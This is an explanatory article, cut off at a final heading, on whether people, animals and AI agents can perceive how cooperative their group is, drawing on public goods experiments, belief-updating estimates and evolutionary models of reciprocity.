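# Can members of a group tell how cooperative the group is? Evidence from people, animals and AI agents

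## What it means to perceive a group's cooperativeness

Group cooperativeness is the average tendency of a group's members to give up something of their own for the group's benefit. Researchers usually measure it as a contribution rate, the share of what members could have given that they actually gave. Economists, psychologists, biologists and, more recently, developers of artificial agents have asked whether a member can tell how cooperative a group is without seeing each other member's actions, and whether the member acts on that knowledge.

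Suppose five people share a pot. In each round, each of them privately decides whether to put in a coin. If the pot holds at least three coins, all five get a reward worth more than a coin, including those who kept theirs. If it holds fewer, nobody gets anything and the coins are lost. The players then see how many coins were put in, but not by whom, and the next round begins. A player who has seen totals of four, four and three now has to decide whether to put in a coin again. That coin affects whether the group gets the reward only if exactly two of the others contribute, so it would help the player to know how cooperative the others are.

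In a volunteer's dilemma, players get the reward only if at least a set number of them contribute. Everyday cases include guard duty, blood donation and stepping in to stop an act of violence (University of Washington, *Researchers get glimpse into a human mind as it makes choices*, 2019). *Modeling other minds* (Khalvati, Park and colleagues, 2019) studied people playing such a game anonymously and argued that they used a form of theory of mind, the ability to represent what others believe, want or intend. On this account, a player who cannot track individuals builds one average "mind" that stands for the whole group.

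A player might have no picture of the group and just repeat whatever has recently earned more (payoff-based learning). That player could behave much like one who perceives how cooperative the group is.

### The public goods game

Most of the laboratory evidence comes from a plainer game with no threshold. In a public goods game each player keeps money or pays it into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, ran what has become the standard version with 140 students in Zurich. Four players start with 20 tokens each. The pot grows by a factor of 1.6, so each token in it returns 0.4 tokens to every player, whoever put it there:

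earnings = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions)

Suppose for simplicity that each player gives either everything or nothing.

| Players who give all 20 | Each contributor earns | Each non-contributor earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

A player who switches from giving 20 tokens to giving nothing keeps those 20 but loses the 8 they would have returned to him, so he gains 12 whatever the other three do. The switch costs the other three 8 tokens each, so the group as a whole loses 12. Economists call the 0.4 the marginal per capita return, which is the amount a player gets back for each unit he contributes. If the return were above 1, there would be no dilemma, because each player would gain by giving. In a group of four, giving would make the whole group poorer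 if the return were below 0.25.

A free rider takes the group's benefit without contributing. A conditional cooperator contributes more when others contribute, or when he or she expects them to. To measure how common each type is, Fischbacher and Gächter gave every participant a table of the 21 possible average contributions of the other three players, from 0 to 20, and asked them to enter their own contribution for each. The answers affected how much money the participants earned. On this measure, 55 percent of the participants were conditional cooperators and 23 percent were free riders, who entered zero in every row. Another 12 percent gave more as others gave more up to a point, then gave less. The remaining 10 percent fitted no category.

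In a single round of this game, someone who only wants money has no use for knowing how cooperative the group is, because keeping everything earns 12 tokens more than giving everything, whatever the others contribute. A conditional cooperator does need to know, because the table gives his or her contribution only once he or she has chosen a row. Choosing a row means estimating what the others will do, and this estimate is the member's belief. Researchers sometimes ask for beliefs directly and sometimes infer them from choices. In ten further rounds, Fischbacher and Gächter asked each player to guess the average contribution of the other three, and paid a small bonus for close guesses.

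### What there is to perceive

A group-level regularity is a pattern in the members' combined behavior that would stay the same if they swapped behaviors with each other. The simplest example is the contribution rate. If four players have 20 tokens each, the rate is 50 percent whether all four give 10 tokens or two give all 20 and two give nothing.

Perceiving a group's cooperativeness can also mean perceiving its prevailing norm. *Differential Effects of Friendship and School Norms on Adolescents' Defending* distinguishes the descriptive norm, which is what members typically do, from the injunctive norm, which is what they expect or approve of. It also distinguishes the actual norm from the norm as a member perceives it, and only the perceived norm can guide anyone's choices.

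A player could judge a group's current level of cooperation correctly and still miss that it is falling. *The stability of conditional cooperation* reports that cooperation in repeated anonymous games starts above the level predicted for selfish players and then declines, though it rarely disappears. In Zurich, the average contribution began at about 8 tokens and fell by roughly 0.6 a round.

A member can know quite a lot about the group while knowing almost nothing about the people in it. For example, a player who gave 10 tokens and earned 26 can use the formula to work out that the pot held 40, so the other three gave 30 between them, or 10 each on average. But the player can't tell who gave what, because there are 331 ways for three players to reach 30, including 10, 10 and 10, or 20, 10 and nothing.

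Cooperativeness is a tendency, and last round's total is only a sample of it. To perceive how cooperative the group is, a member has to use that total to form some expectation about the next round, not just read it off a screen. In the Zurich experiment, the experimenters reshuffled the groups of four after every round, so a player could form expectations only about the pool of 20 or 24 people in the room, not about a fixed group.

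### Four abilities that are easy to confuse

Perceiving a group's cooperativeness means estimating a property of the group, and such an estimate does not have to be built from careful estimates of each member. For example, *Ensemble coding of multiple facial expressions is not affected by attentional load* reports that observers judged the average emotion of several faces more accurately than the emotion of single faces, with a mean error of 9.4 against 13.4. Loading the observers' attention made their judgements of single faces worse but did not affect their judgements of the average. This is at most an analogy for judging cooperativeness, because faces are in plain view and a willingness to contribute to a shared pot is not.

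Recognising which individuals cooperate is a different skill from judging how cooperative a group is, and how well people do it depends on the information they have. Participants in *The Good, the Bad, and the Rare* recognised 99.1 percent of their earlier partners, and about a week later they cooperated more with those who had cooperated than with those who had not. People do much worse when they have only a stranger's photograph to go on. In *The role of facial cues in signalling cooperativeness is limited and nuanced*, Lohse, Sanchez-Pages and Turiegano (2024) showed 300 people photographs of players from an earlier two-person game, told them that half were cooperators, and asked them to pick those out. They were right 50.8 percent of the time, which is no better than chance, so knowing the group's exact cooperation rate did not help them identify the cooperators.

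A person may also contribute because that is the rule. In *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025), participants moved a circle across a screen to a finishing line, earning less the longer they took, and were instructed to wait at a red light. Nobody enforced the instruction, and jumping the light harmed no one. Between 55 and 70 percent waited anyway, giving up about half of what they could have earned. When the researchers varied how many others supposedly obeyed, 20 percent of participants chose to obey at every level, 34 percent at none, and 31 percent only once enough others did. People in that 31 percent have to form a view of the group, but those who always obey do not. If the group happens to be cooperative, the people who always obey would be hard to distinguish from people who had noticed that it was.

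The remaining ability is adjusting to one's own rewards, which a member can do even when the group has no cooperativeness to perceive. In *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, players learned from their earnings even when the rest of their group were computers playing at random.

All four are properties of an individual member, whereas collective intelligence is a property of the group and concerns its performance. Woolley and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, define it as "the general ability of the group to perform a wide variety of tasks". Other writers use the term for the wisdom of crowds, as *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* points out. A group can do well at something its members know nothing about. In *Collective gradient sensing in fish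 schools*, for example, schools of golden shiners follow changing light, yet each shiner's motion depends strongly on its neighbours and shows no correlation with the light gradient. Rummy-nose tetras can each sense the gradient, and their schools track it better. An observer who saw only that both kinds of school moved with the light could not tell which fish had sensed the gradient. Similarly, a team's success at cooperating is poor evidence that any member has an accurate idea of how cooperative the team is.

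### Three tests

To judge whether a member perceives the group's cooperativeness and acts on it, we would want to know whether the member's estimate is accurate, whether it changes with information about the group, and whether the member's behaviour follows the estimate when the member's own reward stays the same.

People can estimate a group's cooperativeness accurately without observing the group, so accuracy alone does not show that they perceived it. Gächter and colleagues paid 95 people who had never done the traffic-light task, and had seen nothing of the group's behaviour, to guess what share of earlier participants had obeyed the rule. The median guess was 60 percent. The true figure was 58 percent among participants who had first answered questions about the payoffs, and 70 percent among those who had not. The guessers may have relied on a general sense of how people behave, or assumed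 that others were like themselves. *Socializing social sampling models* describes a large literature in which people overestimate how common their own attitudes and behaviour are, but a fairly typical person can guess close to the true figure by assuming that others are similar.

An estimate can also be too high or too low and still track changes correctly. In all six Zurich sessions, the players' average belief rose and fell with average contributions but was higher in almost every round. Whether such beliefs count as accurate depends on what the player uses them for. They would be good enough for noticing a decline, but a player who relied on them to match the others exactly would contribute too much.

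A yes-or-no question about a single partner is also a poor way to find out what someone thinks of a group. Before they saw any photographs, the participants in Lohse and colleagues' study played the two-person game themselves. Of these players, 56 percent cooperated, and 66 percent believed that their partner had. The closeness of these figures doesn't show that the players knew the group's rate, because each gave only a yes-or-no answer about one partner. If everybody had known that the rate was 56 percent, the best guess for each of them would have been yes, and the share who believed their partner had cooperated would have been 100 percent.

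Testing whether an observer's estimate changes with the group's behavior helps separate perception of the group from general knowledge of people. In *A Bayesian perspective on observers’ inference of group norms* (Duan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), people watched animations of small groups of cartoon characters and judged how likely it was that the group had a norm of moving in a straight line. Before seeing anyone move, they put the chance at about even. Their estimate fell below one half when a quarter of the characters they watched moved in a straight line, stayed near one half when half did, and rose well above it when three quarters or more did. General knowledge of people cannot produce this pattern, because only the group's behavior changed.

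Perceiving a group's cooperativeness requires information about that particular group. *(Mis)perceiving cooperativeness* (Rossetti, Hilbe and Hauser, 2022), a literature review, notes that people expect more cooperation when the mutual benefit of cooperating is larger. That expectation is sensible, but a person could form it from the rules of the game without knowing anything about the group's members.

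Unlike the observers of the cartoon characters, members usually have something to gain or lose from the group, which makes their behaviour hard to interpret. In the standard game, if the other three players together give 10 tokens more, each player's earnings go up by 4. A player who then contributes more may be responding to the group's generosity or may just be repeating something that went well. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, argue that the usual design cannot distinguish these explanations because it gives players both social information (what other members contributed) and payoff information (what the player earned). They gave some groups only one kind of information, some both and some neither.

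Even this design doesn't fully separate the two explanations. It controls what players see, but a player who understands the formula can still calculate earnings from the group's average, or the average from earnings, as in the example of the 26 tokens.

In Fischbacher and Gächter's contribution table, participants enter how much they would give at each possible group average. Each token given returns 0.4 in every row, and there are no past earnings to learn from, so participants who understand the game and enter larger numbers for higher averages are not doing so to get a better return. The table tests whether people would act on an estimate of the group's average, but because it gives them that average, it doesn't test whether they can estimate it themselves.

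A member may also fail a behavioural test even though it perceives how cooperative the group is. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, 2026) found that several of the language models it tested could name the better-paying action at different levels of risk but hardly changed how much they contributed. Likewise, a human free rider may know exactly how much the others will give and still give nothing.

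## Formal models of when tracking the group pays

When the same group plays more than once, even a selfish player can benefit from knowing how cooperative the group is, because the player can stop contributing if the group gives little back. Theorists study this with evolutionary models, in which they specify a few strategies, calculate what each earns against the others, and let the higher-earning ones spread through inheritance or imitation. Such a model can show whether a strategy that responds to the group's cooperativeness would do better than one that ignores it, but not whether real people or animals can perceive that cooperativeness.

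### Reciprocity by head count

In a repeated two-player game, a player can use tit-for-tat, which means copying the partner's last move. A larger group has no single partner to copy, and a player who stops contributing in response to a free rider also hurts everyone who did contribute. Boyd and Richerson (1988), in *The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups*, studied players who respond to the number of contributors instead. Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente (2014), in *Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation*, describe this kind of strategy, in which a reciprocator contributes in the first round and afterwards only if at least a set number of group members contributed in the round before. The reciprocator needs to know how many members contributed, but not which ones. All other players in the model always free ride.

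Suppose a tenth of a large population are strict reciprocators, who keep contributing only if everybody contributed, and groups form at random. In a pair, a reciprocator's partner is also a reciprocator with probability 0.1. In a group of eight, all seven others are reciprocators with probability 0.1⁷, or one in ten million. If any member is not a reciprocator, cooperation ends after the first round.

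A long enough game could in principle make up for those odds. Say that contributing costs 1 and that the pot grows by a factor of 1.5 before the players share it equally. In a pair, the reciprocator gets back 0.75 of the first contribution and so loses 0.25, then gains 0.5 in each later round if the partner is also a reciprocator. In a group of eight, the first loss is 0.8125. Reciprocators do better than free riders over T rounds if:

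pair: 0.1 × 0.5 × (T − 1) > 0.25, so T > 6

group of eight: 0.1⁷ × 0.5 × (T − 1) > 0.8125, so T > 16 million

A more tolerant reciprocator might keep contributing when only three of the eight members do, including itself. In this game it would lose by doing so, because each contributor would get back only 0.56 of the 1 it put in. If the pot is multiplied by 4 instead, each gets back 1.5. A tolerant reciprocator finds exactly two others in about 12 percent of groups, and there its own contribution keeps cooperation going. In another 3 percent it finds more than two, and would have earned more by free riding on them. With the larger pot, tolerant reciprocators beat free riders if the game lasts at least 12 rounds, whereas strict ones would need about 1.7 million.

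This doesn't explain how reciprocators became a tenth of the population. If only one person in a thousand is a tolerant reciprocator, the 12 rounds become about 48,000. Boyd and colleagues think the starting point matters for two reasons. Cooperation that depends on what others do seems to be very rare among primates, so human ancestors probably lacked it. Repeated interaction with rewards and punishments can also keep almost any common behaviour stable, including spite, so showing that reciprocity is stable doesn't explain why it evolved.

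### When reciprocators cluster

Rare reciprocators can spread if they end up in the same groups more often than they would by chance. The usual measure of this clustering is relatedness. For a rare inherited strategy, it is roughly the probability that another member of a carrier's group also carries the strategy.

The 1988 model allowed for relatedness but assumed that each group member was equally likely to share the strategy, whatever the other members were like. Boyd and colleagues object that shared ancestry is clustered in real populations, so if two members of a band both carry a strategy, the others are more likely to carry it too. In a band of ten with a relatedness of 0.07, a rare reciprocator would find itself with at least eight reciprocators in the band about once in four million bands under the 1988 assumption, but about once in 5,000 under Boyd and colleagues' formula. The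 two models differ much less when relatedness is low.

Even with clumping, whether reciprocators can spread depends heavily on group size and how many contributors they require. Boyd and colleagues cite two genetic estimates of relatedness among living foragers, 0.01 and 0.07. In bands of ten, reciprocators who require three contributors can spread at fairly low relatedness if the band interacts more than about 100 times, which seems reasonable for food sharing but less so for war. In bands of forty, they need relatedness near the top of that range. Reciprocators who require 80 percent of the band to contribute can spread only in small bands with high relatedness and many interactions.

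Schonmann and Boyd (2016), in *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups*, worked out how much relatedness such strategies need when groups are large. A 2014 draft by Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente gives the approximation in a compact form:

R ≈ −ln(1 − θ) / [ln((T − 1) × gain / loss) − ln(1 − θ)]

Here R is the required relatedness, θ is the minimum share of contributors a reciprocator insists on, and T is the number of rounds. The gain is what a contributor earns per round when the group just meets the threshold θ, and the loss is what a contributor loses when almost nobody else contributes. If θ is small and T is large, R is roughly θ / ln(T). With 100 rounds and a gain equal to the loss, a reciprocator who insists on 10 percent needs a relatedness of about 0.02, one who insists on 40 percent needs 0.10, and one who insists on 80 percent needs 0.26, about that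 of half-siblings. Longer games lower the required relatedness only slowly, because R depends on the logarithm of T.

Tolerance makes it easier for reciprocators to spread but also limits how common they become. As they spread, more free riders end up in groups that keep cooperating anyway, until both types do equally well and reciprocators are a minority. The draft compares this to public radio in the United States, which a small fraction of listeners pay for. This outcome doesn't fit cases such as warfare among the Turkana of Kenya, in which nearly all men take part. Boyd and colleagues think punishment explains such cases better, since a few punishers can be enough to make everyone contribute. But punishers who act only when enough others will join them need to know how many other punishers are in the group. Schonmann and Boyd note that to find out, they have to punish or give something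 up to signal that they are willing to.

### One experience in place of a count

Reciprocators who count cooperators need to see the group's total, but an individual often knows only how others have treated it. In *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024) distinguish three things people may consider before helping someone: how that person treated them (direct reciprocity), how that person treated others (indirect reciprocity), and how others in general have treated them (generalised reciprocity). Generalised reciprocity means helping anyone after receiving help from someone, so it requires no memory of who did what. In *Evolution of cooperation by generalized reciprocity* (2005), a player needs to remember only its last encounter, even if it was with a different partner. *Generalized Reciprocity in Rats* studies the same rule in animals.

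The last encounter works as a sample of one from the group. If members help in 70 percent of encounters, a player who follows this rule will help about 70 percent of the time. If the group's rate falls to 40 percent, the player's rate will fall to about the same level. An observer could think the player keeps an estimate of the group's cooperativeness and tries to match it, although the player remembers only the last encounter.

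A single free rider can do a lot of damage under this rule, because the player it refuses will then refuse someone else, who may have been cooperating all along. In *Cooperation among non-relatives evolves by state-dependent generalized reciprocity*, Barta, McNamara and colleagues found that the rule can evolve if a player's decisions depend on its internal state, even in large groups, where this damage might be expected to prevent it.

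Stewart and Raihani (2023), in *Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping*, examined the effect of group size in a related model. People meet in pairs, and each decides whether to pay a cost to give the other a larger benefit. Each player sorts the people outside its close circle into groups and treats all members of a group alike. (These are categories of partners, not teams that share a pot.) The probability that a player helps a member of a group is:

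p = s × (k / n) + r

where k of the group's n members helped in the previous round, r is the player's baseline willingness to help, and s is how strongly the player responds to the group's average. If a player puts everyone outside the circle into one group, this becomes generalised reciprocity.

In this model, cooperation becomes easier to invade roughly in proportion to the square of n. A player who knows only the average can't withhold help from just the one who defected, as a player who knows partners individually can, and so has to treat the whole group a little worse. When the benefit of help was 20 times its cost, people were more likely than not to help members of groups of up to about 50. The limit fell to about 10 when the benefit was five times the cost.

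Stewart and Raihani also reduced players' payoffs to reflect the mental effort of remembering individuals. As that reduction grew, players kept fewer people in their close circle and sorted the rest into coarser groups. So a member may do well to judge the group as a whole because judging each person takes too much effort. But the resulting judgements were not especially accurate. Even where cooperation was common, players tended to underestimate how likely a member of a group was to cooperate.

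### Reputations for whole groups

In *Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game with collective reputations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a player considers a group good if it considers at least a share λ of the members good. In a group of ten, each player judges the other nine, so λ = 0.4 requires at least four good members and λ = 0.9 requires all nine.

After each game, observers update each player's reputation based on what the player did and whether the rest of the group counted as good. They follow one of eight norms, known as the leading eight, which all favour cooperating with those judged good but differ in how to treat those judged bad. Wei and colleagues tested each norm against players who always contribute and players who never do, in a population of 60 where observers misread 5 percent of actions.

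A moderate λ sustained cooperation best. With a low λ, free riders could keep collecting from groups that others still considered good. With a high λ, few groups counted as good, so even players who followed the norm often withheld contributions, and observers had trouble telling their refusals from free riding. At λ = 0.9, four of the eight norms gave good reputations to more than 70 percent of the players who never contributed. Near the best value of λ, four norms sustained some cooperation even when the marginal per capita return was below 0.5.

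The result is about how demanding a player's judgement of the group should be once the player has opinions of its members. It doesn't show that a player could judge the group without those opinions. The players in Wei and colleagues' model see everyone's action in their own games and most actions in other people's, so they know far more than members who see only a total.

### The Bayesian Reciprocator

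Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built an agent that reasons about why others act as they do. Their Bayesian Reciprocator considers what type each other player might be, for example selfish, altruistic, or a Bayesian Reciprocator like itself. After each action it shifts belief toward the types that would have been likely to act that way. It then chooses the action with the highest value, where:

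value = own payoff + sum over the others of (their payoff × belief that they are the same type)

In effect, the agent infers whether others value the welfare of cooperative players like itself, and values them accordingly. Suppose it can pay 1 to give a partner 3. It starts with a belief of 0.5 that a stranger is of its own type, so giving is worth −1 + 3 × 0.5 = 0.5, and it gives. If the partner had moved first and kept the money, the agent's belief would drop below 0.05, because both an altruist and a fellow Bayesian Reciprocator would have given, barring a slip. Giving would then be worth less than −0.85, so the agent would keep its money too. If the partner had refused only after the agent had refused, the belief would drop less, because a Bayesian Reciprocator might also have retaliated.

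Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the Bayesian Reciprocator in simulated populations of ten, where the costs, benefits and options changed from one interaction to the next. Selfish players did best when each pair met only once or twice. When pairs met three or more times, the Bayesian Reciprocator became the most common type. It also did well when players never met twice but could watch each other, as long as they saw enough of each other's actions and rarely misread them. When players saw every action, selfish players took over if observers misread 7.5 percent or more of the actions.

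In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, the Bayesian Reciprocator competed against well-known strategies, including tit-for-tat and its more forgiving variants. It was the most common strategy under nearly all the conditions tested. The older cooperative strategies failed once players made mistakes in more than about 10 percent of their actions, while the Bayesian Reciprocator still worked at two to three times that rate. It accumulates evidence over many rounds, so a single defection by a partner it already trusts has little effect on how it treats that partner.

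The agent, though, keeps a separate belief about each of the other players rather than one about the group, and it needs to see who did what. It also starts out knowing which types of player exist. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that future agents could learn their starting belief about strangers from experience with several partners. That belief would be an estimate of how cooperative people in the group tend to be. Other models, fitted to human choices, update a belief from the group's total alone.

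### When perception evolves or costs something

None of these models asks whether natural selection would favour accurate perception in the first place. In Salahshour (2025), *Perceptual Rationality*, what evolves is each player's perception of the game. Players of a one-round public goods game inherit an impression of what contributing costs and what it brings, and contribute if the perceived benefit is larger. In one version they also inherit a degree of sociality s, between 0 and 1, which sets how much weight they put on their groupmates' average perception. A player contributes if:

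(1 − s) × A + s × B > 0

where A is the player's own perception of benefit minus cost and B is the average among the others. For example, a player with A = −0.2 in a group with B = 0.3 contributes if s is 0.5 but not if it is 0.3.

This makes behaviour depend on what the other group members think contributing is worth, not on how much they contribute. Cooperation evolved in this version, though full cooperation was uncommon. Players who saw contributing as worthwhile tended to evolve more sociality. In a simplified version with eight types, none was evolutionarily stable. Players who copied the group's perception did well against committed free riders but badly against committed cooperators, who lost to free riders. So paying attention to the group never becomes the best policy for everyone, because its value depends on which other types are present.

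Salahshour's results also give a reason not to expect accurate perceptions. Selection acted strongly on whether players contributed but weakly, if at all, on the perceptions behind the choice. If two players ignore the group, one who thinks the benefit is slightly above the cost behaves the same way as one who thinks it is far above, so selection cannot favour the one who is closer to the truth.

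*Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026) models players who learn the risk of a shared loss rather than how cooperative their group is. Six players each have 1 unit and can contribute 0.1 of it. If fewer than three contribute, there is some probability, which varies at random from game to game, that all six lose what they have left. Adaptive players give up some of their payoff to learn that probability, and contribute only if it is above their tolerance threshold.

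Selection favoured adaptive players when the observation cost was low and the threshold was moderate, with the best results near 0.5. For most combinations of cost and threshold, they took over the population less often than chance alone would predict. Middle thresholds probably did best because players with a threshold near 0 contribute almost every time and those with a threshold near 1 almost never do, so the information rarely changes what either does. Adaptive players raised cooperation only when their thresholds were low and lowered it when their thresholds were high, so the conditions that favoured them did not always benefit the group.

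### Conditions that favour perceiving the group

The case for tracking cooperativeness is strongest when a group meets many times, so that gains in later rounds can make up for wasted early contributions. The group should also be small, or its reciprocators should be willing to keep contributing when only a minority of members do, and cooperation at that level must benefit those who sustain it. While reciprocators are rare, they also need to cluster in the same groups. Clustering makes some groups much more cooperative than others, so it is useful to know how much a group contributed in the first round. If all groups were alike, a member could do just as well by following a fixed habit.

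Getting the information must also require little sacrifice, though how little is unclear. In Boyd and colleagues' model, reciprocators learn the total without error and give up nothing to do so. Players in Zhou and colleagues' model do give up some of their payoff for information, but it is about something else. By analogy, a member should be willing to give up some payoff to learn how cooperative the group is only if the answer might change its decision. In the game with five players and a threshold of three coins, this requires that the other four sometimes contribute exactly two coins, one short of the threshold.

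These conditions favour following the group, which a player can do with a head count or the memory of one encounter. The Bayesian Reciprocator's tolerance of mistakes suggests that keeping a running estimate becomes more useful when single observations are unreliable, although that agent was estimating individuals rather than the group.

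## Experiments that ask people what they expect of their group

Experimenters can ask players how cooperative they think their group is, and pay them for accurate answers. They can then compare the answers with what the group actually gave and with what the players themselves gave.

### Beliefs over ten rounds

Fischbacher and Gächter asked students in Zurich to guess the other three players' average contribution in each of the experiment's ten rounds. An exact guess earned three extra points, a guess off by one token earned two, and a guess off by two tokens earned one. After each round the students saw their group's total and then joined a new group. They couldn't recognise anyone from an earlier round, so they had little reason to contribute just to build a reputation.

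In a separate task, the students filled in the contribution table and also chose one ordinary contribution. To give the tables real consequences, the experimenters picked one member of each group at random and took that person's contribution from the row of their table that matched the average of the other three members' ordinary contributions. In three sessions the students filled in the table first, and in the other three they played the ten rounds first. The tables looked much the same either way, so ten rounds of watching others free ride didn't change what people said they would give at a particular average. Students also had to answer ten questions about the rules correctly before they started, which somewhat weakens the objection that conditional cooperation is just confusion.

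Beliefs about the group should matter to the conditional cooperators, who made up 55 percent of the students, and to the 12 percent Fischbacher and Gächter call "triangle contributors", whose giving rose and then fell as others gave more. These beliefs should not matter to the free riders.

From the guesses, Fischbacher and Gächter estimated how students revised their beliefs from one round to the next:

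belief = 0.415 × others' last average contribution + 0.569 × own last belief + 0.118

Suppose a student expected the others to give 10 tokens on average and they gave 6. The student's next belief is 2.49 + 5.69 + 0.118, or about 8.3, so it moves a little less than halfway from 10 to 6. Each belief depends partly on the previous one, so one round's average keeps affecting later beliefs. Its weight is 0.415 in the next belief, about 0.24 in the second and about 0.13 in the third.

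Moving only part of the way was sensible because the three people a student had just played with were a small sample of the people in the room, and most of the next three would be different. The weights were about the same in the first five rounds as in the last five, whereas a Bayesian estimating a fixed quantity would give each new observation less weight as evidence built up.

This way of updating also helps explain why beliefs ran above actual giving. Fischbacher and Gächter's trend lines put the average belief at 9.2 tokens in round 2, when the average contribution was 7.1. By round 10, the average belief was 3.1 and the average contribution was 2.0. If contributions fall by 0.6 tokens a round, someone who follows the estimated rule will overestimate them by about 1.5 tokens throughout the decline, because the belief is partly based on earlier rounds, when people gave more. Slow updating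 could therefore explain much of the error without wishful thinking.

To see whether the students acted on their beliefs, Fischbacher and Gächter looked up each stated belief in the student's own table and took the entry there as a prediction. Leaving out the students who fitted none of the types, the best fit was:

contribution = 0.443 × predicted contribution + 0.545 × belief − 0.318

A student who expects 10 tokens from the others, and whose table lists 6 for that amount, would give about 7.8. So students gave more than their tables implied but less than they expected from the others. The tables predicted behaviour better in the second half, when the weight on their prediction rose to 0.614. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that students may have given extra early on, hoping to keep everyone's expectations up, even though the groups kept changing.

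### Why giving falls

Contributions might fall because people come to expect less from each other, or because people give less than they expect others to give. Fischbacher and Gächter used simulations to separate these explanations. They started simulated players with the students' real first-round beliefs and contributions, then varied how the players updated their beliefs and how they decided how much to contribute.

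When the simulated players updated their beliefs as the students did but gave exactly what they expected from others, contributions stayed at about 8 tokens. The two weights in the updating rule add up to 0.984. Even taking that sum literally and ignoring the rule's small constant, updating alone would lower giving by at most 14 percent over the remaining nine rounds. When the players instead gave what the students' tables and beliefs predicted, contributions fell almost exactly as they had in the laboratory, so beliefs fell because giving fell.

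The students' average table shows how this works:

contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × others' average contribution

If everyone follows this schedule and expects the others to repeat their last contribution, contributions that start at 8 tokens fall to 4.4, then 2.8, 2.1 and 1.9, and settle near 1.7, where people give what they expect others to give. This decline happens even though nobody in the group is a free rider. Fischbacher and Gächter found that replacing the real mix of students with identical average ones made little difference until the last few rounds, when contributions kept falling in the real mix but levelled off among the identical players.

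Giving fell much faster in the simulation where players expected each round to repeat the last than it did among the students. So the students' slowness to lower their expectations probably kept cooperation going longer. If they had noticed sooner how uncooperative the group was becoming, they might well have earned less.

This evidence doesn't rule out payoff-based learning, though, because Fischbacher and Gächter's equations for contributions don't include past earnings. A student might contribute less because of a disappointing payoff and separately report expecting less from others. Experimenters can avoid this problem by changing what people know about a group before they have earned anything from it.

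### Telling people who is in their group

In *Trust, Beliefs and Cooperation*, Kim, Putterman and Zhang had 120 Brown University students start with a trust game, in which one player can send money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver decides how much to send back. Every student made decisions in both roles. Kim and colleagues then ranked the 20 students in each session by how much they had sent and by how much they had returned.

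Each student then made one contribution of up to 20 tokens in each of five groups of five. The experimenters formed one group at random. For each of the other four groups, they told the student that the rest of the group had a high average rank (above 12, where 20 is the highest) or a low one (below 8) for sending or for returning. Students got no feedback until the end.

| What students knew about the other four | Average contribution |
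|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.6 |
| High rank for sending | 11.5 |
| Low rank for sending | 4.9 |
| High rank for returning | 11.2 |
| Low rank for returning | 4.6 |

Students' stated beliefs about the others' contributions moved in the same direction. For each extra token they expected from a high-ranked group compared with a low-ranked one, students gave the high-ranked group about 0.65 tokens more. Once Kim and colleagues took this into account, what students thought the others expected from them made no detectable difference to how much they gave.

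Payoff-based learning can't explain these results, because the students had no payoffs to learn from. They also worked out for themselves that rank mattered. The experimenters gave no amounts and said they broke ties at random, so as far as the students knew, everyone could have sent the same amount. However, the students saw all five descriptions in a row, which may have encouraged them to treat the groups differently. They were also reacting to descriptions, so the experiment doesn't show that they could have detected differences between the groups from the groups' behaviour.

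It is less clear whether such descriptions matter once a group has played together for a while. Gächter and Thöni (2005), in *Social Learning and Voluntary Cooperation among Like-Minded People*, had Swiss students contribute once in groups of three, then sorted them into new groups by how much they had given. They told the students about the sorting and what their new groupmates had contributed. Over the next ten rounds, the sorted groups gave an average of 13.9 tokens out of 20, compared with 9.5 in random groups. The most cooperative third of sorted groups gave 18.4, compared with 14.1 for the most cooperative third of random groups.

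But students in a sorted group both had similar groupmates and knew it. Gächter and Thöni point out that separating the two effects would require an experiment in which people are sorted but not told. Junikka, Molleman and colleagues ran a version of this with 240 people in *Assortment, but not knowledge of assortment, affects cooperation and individual success*. After ten rounds in changing groups of four, some participants moved into fixed groups with others who had given similar amounts. Half of these participants learned how their group ranked, for example that its members were 13th to 16th out of 16. Groups of more cooperative people gave more, but telling people about the sorting had no detectable effect on giving.

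*One bad apple*, by de Oliveira, Croson and Eckel (2014), reports a similar result. Selfish members lowered the contributions of conditional cooperators, and a larger number of selfish members lowered them further, but the results did not depend on whether people had information about the mix of types. Guido, Robbett and Romaniuc (2018) surveyed 62 papers on how groups form and found that cooperators are highly sensitive to free riders, however the groups formed.

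These results are compatible with Kim and colleagues' if a description matters mainly when people have no better information. After every round of Junikka and colleagues' experiment, players saw what each groupmate had given, so those who hadn't heard about the sorting could soon tell what sort of group they were in. But they could also have adjusted to their earnings without forming any view of the group, and we can't tell from the experiment which they did.

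People who know that their groupmates are selfish don't always give less, either. The least cooperative third of Gächter and Thöni's participants had given an average of only 0.8 tokens before the sorting. They then contributed substantial amounts to their new groups, at least as much as the least cooperative random groups did, until giving collapsed in the final round. One explanation Gächter and Thöni offer is that these students saw that there was nobody to free ride on, so they had to cooperate to make any money.

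Nagatsu, Larsen and colleagues (2018), in *Making good cider out of bad apples*, examined this more closely in pairs. When two selfish players each knew that the other was selfish, they gave slightly less than selfish players who didn't know. In a second phase, players also told their partner how much they expected the partner to give. Contributions in the informed selfish pairs then rose for most of the phase and fell to zero in the last round. The result is tentative because only ten people were in this condition, but it suggests that someone can correctly believe that a partner is selfish and still expect the partner to contribute for now.

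### Attitudes and beliefs in different societies

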